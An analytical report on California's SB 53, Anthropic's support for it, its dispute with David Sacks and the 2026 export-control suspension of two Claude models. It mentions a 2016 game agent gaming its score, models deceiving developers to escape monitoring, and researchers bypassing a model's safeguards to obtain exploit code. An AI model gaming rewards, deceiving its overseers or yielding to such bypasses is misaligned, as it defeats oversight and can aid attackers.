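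A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces these risks, secures its model weights and uses outside evaluators. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts about a model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

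All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, though Anthropic had treated such theft as a national security problem in its advice to the White House. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can count before anyone is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

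Developers may not punish or silence employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities or to responsible colleagues. These protections cover staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, while other employees rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

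The legislature cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill, though the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* gives $10 million for repeated violations. Only the attorney general can seek the fine, and only from large developers. For Anthropic, $1 million was about two hours' revenue in 2025, so bad publicity would probably deter it more than the fine.

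The law also allows fines for large developers that break their own frameworks. This makes a company's safety promises enforceable, but the company writes them and the law sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer with a vague framework runs less risk of a fine than one with a precise framework.

### Anthropic's reasons for endorsing it

Anthropic (2025) announced its support for SB 53 on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company attached no conditions, so TechCrunch's "endorses" was accurate. Anthropic said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

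This fits what Amodei had written in June. SB 53 is a narrow transparency law, and it does not apply where federal law preempts it. State laws may also help a company that wants a federal standard by giving its competitors a reason to want one too, though Anthropic did not cite this as a motive.

Anthropic acknowledged that the law would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Compliance would therefore cost Anthropic little, so its endorsement is weak evidence that it would accept sacrifices. But the law still makes it harder for any large developer, including Anthropic, to cut back its safety and disclosure programmes, which Anthropic argued competition could tempt developers to do.

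The charge of regulatory capture is hard to apply to SB 53 because its heaviest duties fall on companies with over $500 million in revenue, and a startup that stays below the computing threshold has no duties under it. Anthropic might gain an advantage over large competitors that disclose less, though they can also write their own frameworks.

Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after legislators amended it. During the bill's passage, they had dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine by 90%. Anthropic listed improvements it wanted later, including more detail on safety tests and a power for regulators to update the rules, but it did not ask for the audits or the higher fine to be restored. By June 2026, it was asking for mandatory outside testing.

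Anthropic also warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan may not have counted operations exactly as the law does, but if the two counts are close, SB 53 does not require risk summaries for many of the models Anthropic now sells.

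### The trade groups' objections

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless the legislature made changes. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the September amendments.

Those amendments addressed many of the complaints. Besides dropping the audits and cutting the fine, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, and made risk assessments of internally used models confidential. They also took away the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers. Each change made the law easier to accept but reduced what the public or the state would learn from it.

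Newsom's objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, because two companies could train equally dangerous models and only the one with the higher revenue would have to publish its risk assessments. The legislature explained in the law that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and that their models might need further legislation later. Starting in 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

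TechNet, which had also supported the moratorium, wanted Congress to build a national framework. SB 53 partly accommodates this, though it doesn't help developers that face different rules in other states. The Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead of the state's, and the law preempts recent local rules on the same risks.

### After SB 53

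SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. California can now fine Anthropic for breaking its Frontier Compliance Framework. The state probably can't fine the company for breaking a promise that appears only in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, unless the company also misleads the public about it.

New York and Illinois have followed California. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei credits Anthropic with helping to pass all three states' laws, a role that David Sacks held against the company. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that developers with over $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to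 the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

A large developer will soon have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, and Illinois will require an audit. This is a small version of the patchwork that the moratorium's supporters predicted, but it affects only a few very large companies, which can follow the strictest rule everywhere.

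Federal politicians have kept trying to override state AI laws. After the Senate vote, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working towards preemption. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also revived Cruz's method by directing the Commerce Department to withhold some BEAD money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 remained in force in November 2026.

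The dispute has also drawn campaign money. Leading the Future, a political action committee whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, favours a single national framework over separate state laws. It said it had raised $125 million in 2025, more than six times Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action. Public First Action opposes overriding state laws, while Amodei has proposed that a federal standard should eventually replace them. The two positions are compatible as long as Congress has no such standard. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 midterms. The news site Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and that strong federal AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

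## The dispute with David Sacks and the Trump administration

On 14 October 2025, five weeks after Anthropic endorsed SB 53, White House adviser David Sacks accused the company of regulatory capture. He left his post in March 2026 but repeated the accusation that August. Two months earlier, the administration had used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market.

### The October 2025 exchange

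The quarrel began with *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a talk that Jack Clark gave at a conference in Berkeley and published on 13 October. Clark compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes are only clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark wrote, the light shows "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

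Clark based his fear partly on tests of Anthropic's latest model, which increasingly behaved as though it knew it was an AI system. He also recalled a game-playing program that he and Dario Amodei had written about at OpenAI in 2016. Instead of finishing a boat race, it drove in circles, crashing and catching fire, because it scored more points that way. He thought developers were still training systems towards goals that only roughly match what they want.

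His requests were modest. He wanted AI companies to listen to labour groups, religious leaders and the wider public, and he urged people to force the companies to publish data on employment, mental health and misaligned systems. But he wrote that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", which anyone who already suspected a plan could read as evidence of one.

Sacks answered on X the next day. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him as accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Clark's essay doesn't mention state laws, but Governor Newsom had signed SB 53 about two weeks earlier. There had been other friction. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing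 between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* notes that Amodei was absent from a dinner Trump gave for technology executives in September, and that Anthropic had reportedly refused to let federal law enforcement use its models for domestic surveillance.

*Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) describes how others then took sides. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, shared one of Sacks's posts and criticised an "AI safety industrial complex". He said that safety groups had long been allied with the left, were angry about losing influence, and were using California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country".

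Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". He disclosed that Greylock has invested in Anthropic. Sacks replied that Hoffman was "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump". Elon Musk, who runs the competitor xAI, endorsed Sacks's reply. Hoffman had left xAI off his list of responsible developers.

Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic. He pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use, and said the company had chosen to portray itself "as a foe of the Trump administration".

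### Amodei's statement

On 21 October, Amodei (2025) published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* in response to what he called "inaccurate claims". He didn't name Sacks, and he twice quoted or praised Vice President JD Vance's remarks on AI. The table lists the criticisms he addressed, some of which he only implied.

| Criticism | Amodei's answer |
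|---|---|
| Anthropic opposes the administration | It has a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Department of War (the Pentagon), offers Claude to federal agencies for $1, and praised the AI Action Plan |
| It hires from one political side | It employs Republicans and Democrats, and its advisory council includes former senior Trump officials |
| It fought the president's budget bill | It objected to one provision, the state-law moratorium, and would prefer a federal standard |
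| SB 53 harms startups | The law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic proposed an early version of that exemption; tens of thousands of startups are its customers |
| State laws could hand China the lead | Selling American chips to China is the real danger, and Anthropic gave up revenue by refusing to serve Chinese-controlled companies |
| Its models are uniquely biased | The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, found its main model less biased than most major competitors'; in a Stanford study, users rated many other models as more biased |

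The two studies are good evidence that Claude is not *uniquely* biased, though Amodei conceded that no model is balanced in every reply. He overstated the exemption in SB 53, which still gives smaller frontier developers some duties. But few startups train frontier models, so his main point still holds.

The government contracts show that Anthropic worked with the administration, but they don't bear on whether it sought regulatory capture, since a company trying to shape regulation would also want good relations with government. Amodei's record was mixed. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reports that he had supported the administration's relaxed approach to regulation in September, but he had also once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord", according to Nolan.

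### Sacks's own position

Sacks, a former chief operating officer of PayPal, co-founded Craft Ventures, a technology venture capital firm, in 2017. He held a part-time government appointment as a "special government employee", which allowed him to work for the government for up to 130 days a year without Senate confirmation or full financial disclosure.

Critics objected that Sacks could influence policies affecting his own investments. He and Craft sold their direct holdings of cryptocurrency before he took office, but he kept investments in crypto startups. An investor in startups has a reason to oppose rules that might burden them. If a financial interest discredited an argument, it would discredit Sacks's as well as Anthropic's and Hoffman's.

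Sacks remained co-chair of the president's council of science advisers after March 2026. He also co-hosts *All-In*, a technology and politics podcast, where the dispute resumed in August.

### Anthropic's proposal of June 2026

By then Anthropic was asking for much more than SB 53 requires. In an essay of 10 June, Amodei argued that transparency laws had been suitable when nobody knew what form the risks would take, but that governments now needed binding rules. The turning point for him was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. He wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block or reverse a model's release.

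Under the framework Anthropic (2026) published with the essay, the rules would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. That computing threshold is a tenth of SB 53's, so the rules could cover Claude models that the California law does not.

These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months. An outside evaluator with no financial interest in the developer would see the full report, examine the models and publish a review.

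A government agency could act in four situations:

- The developer had not completed or published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with its safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models until it had fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic suggested several optional limits to prevent abuse: that the agency might have to sue to obtain these remedies, that it should treat all developers alike, that it should not be able to act on its own judgement of risk, and that courts should hear challenges quickly. A legislature could therefore use the document to create either a strong regulator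 or a fairly weak one.

If lawmakers adopted the last of those limits, the agency would depend heavily on the evaluators. Anthropic admitted that companies might look for lenient evaluators, and suggested that the government rate them and randomly assign the best ones in important cases.

The company also set stricter conditions for preemption. In 2025 Amodei had been willing to let a federal transparency standard replace state ones. Now Anthropic said Congress should override state laws only if it passed rules at least as strong as the whole framework, and only on the subjects those rules covered.

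### The order of 12 June

Two days after the essay, the Commerce Department used other means to block Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while only selected organisations could use Mythos 5, for defensive cybersecurity.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It required the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

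The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* describes tense calls between Amodei and senior officials before the order. One official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Sacks, now out of office, supported the order and said the problem should be easy to resolve.

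Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also urged the government to lift the order. They wrote that the models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good".

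Anthropic repeated that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This is consistent with its June proposal, under which an agency would have needed one of the four grounds and perhaps a court's approval. The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, and officials had not made the order public when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it.

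The legal basis was also uncertain. The export regulations cover technology that leaves the country or reaches foreigners, but a customer abroad who uses Claude sends requests to Anthropic's servers and never receives the model. According to Lawfare, it is "far from clear" that such remote use counts as an export. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) quotes the policy researcher Helen Toner, who called export control "very poorly suited" to the purpose because it took a tool for cyberdefence away from allies. The article also notes that an executive order signed earlier that month gave the government no mechanism to stop a release, which may explain why officials turned to export law.

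Anthropic settled the matter by negotiation, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result "a fragile truce". Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stopped more harmless coding work. It promised the government earlier access to new models, and staff and computing power for testing. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

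### Whether Anthropic's warnings invited the order

Critics said Anthropic had helped cause the ban by describing its products as dangerous. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), republished from the Financial Times, counted words in statements by the company and Amodei. About five in every 1,000 words concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

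The warnings may well have made officials quicker to believe the Amazon report. But the count includes words about regulation and restrictions as well as danger, so it would rise even when Anthropic was arguing against a restriction. OpenAI's experience also suggests that the government could step in without frequent warnings. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, though this was a request rather than an order like the one Anthropic received.

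In this episode, the argument Nvidia had made about chip exports also applied to Anthropic's models. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) warned that restrictions could hurt American AI companies, whose valuations depend on worldwide adoption. European politicians responded to the shutdown by calling for their own AI systems. Jensen Huang had similarly predicted that foreign customers would turn to other chipmakers. In its 2025 advice to the White House, Anthropic had itself asked for export restrictions on some model weights, though not on ordinary customers' use of a model.

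### "A DMV for AI"

In August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker said on *All-In* that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". An Anthropic spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense". *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) recounts the argument that followed, in which Sacks again accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that only it could easily follow.

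Amodei replied on X that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He said Anthropic tried to design rules that slowed frontier companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing, but denied that this would leave only one or a few companies. Baker had complained that Amodei was turning the public against AI, and Amodei answered that people distrusted the industry because it had not yet delivered the benefits it promised. Sacks noted that Amodei had not directly addressed the remark Baker attributed to him.

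Sacks then compared an AI regulator to the DMV, the state agencies that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. He predicted that models would wait for approval while China moved ahead without the same constraints.

This objection applies more to Amodei's comparison with aircraft certification than to Anthropic's framework. Under the framework, a developer must publish its tests and hire an evaluator, but it doesn't have to wait for an agency's permission before each release. Releases could still be delayed because, as Anthropic acknowledged, a mature system of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist. Sacks's point about China is harder to dismiss. Kahn replies that China already has stricter rules on labelling AI-generated content, but those rules do little to slow the development of a powerful model.

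Sacks had supported the June order, which blocked a model even though no standard for doing so had been published. Accepting emergency powers is consistent with opposing a permanent regulator, but emergency powers are harder for developers to plan around.

### The administration's position by December 2026

In a separate dispute, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In late July, *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* (Constantin, 2026) still described the company as blacklisted, a year after the $200 million agreement that Amodei had cited.

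President Trump's own tone softened during the autumn. In September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. By early November he said he didn't "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. But later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*. So at the start of December the administration accepted that AI carried risks but still opposed the kind of regulator Anthropic wanted.

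### Testing the capture argument

Sacks's accusation rests on three premises: Anthropic gains from the rules it supports, those rules burden its rivals more than they burden Anthropic, and Anthropic issues its warnings to get the rules adopted.

Anthropic does gain from some of the rules, such as chip controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors. It could also benefit from limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often far more cheaply than Claude. Constantin reports that in July 2026 Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign an open letter against restricting these models, while Google and OpenAI signed. Declining to sign did not amount to asking for a ban, and Amodei said in August that he wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models". Doescher (2026) argued in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on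 top* that Anthropic cannot afford to lose its place in an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate.

Other rules would cost Anthropic money. Under the June framework, fines would increase with global revenue, and the power to block releases would apply to its most capable models. The June order showed how expensive that power could be.

Whether the rules burden rivals more than Anthropic depends on the rival. Most startups fall outside both SB 53's main duties and the June framework, which is strong evidence against Sacks's claim that Anthropic wants to crush small companies. He has a better case on the moratorium, because Anthropic's opposition helped preserve state laws that affect ordinary businesses. But many state officials also opposed the moratorium, so his phrase "principally responsible" is an exaggeration.

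Medium-sized rivals have more reason to complain. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion in August 2026, roughly 130 times the framework's $500 million threshold. A developer just above that threshold would have to produce the same reports with far less money. The framework would also cover developers that meet an alternative threshold of $1 billion in research spending, including a well-funded newcomer with almost no sales. SB 53 treats such a company as a small developer.

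Developers of open-weight models would have the most trouble. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because it ran the model on servers it controlled, but a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Users can also remove the safeguards from those copies, so an evaluator might rate the same model as riskier when its weights are public. Applying the same rules to all developers would therefore favour Anthropic's business model. This advantage could be a sign of regulatory capture or reflect a real difference in danger.

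The premise about fear is the weakest. Clark and Amodei were writing about badly behaved AI in 2016, more than four years before Anthropic existed, so they did not invent the concern to sell Claude or hamper its competitors. But their early work doesn't show that every later warning is free of commercial motives.

Even proof of a selfish motive would not show that a rule is bad, as Kahn illustrates with San Francisco's restaurants. Health and labour rules probably favour large chains, which can spread the cost of compliance, yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because restaurants are cheap to open, while there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so deterring even one newcomer would matter. But a newcomer would be exempt from Anthropic's proposed rules until it was earning $500 million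 or spending $1 billion a year, and by then an outside evaluation would probably cost little compared with its computing bill.
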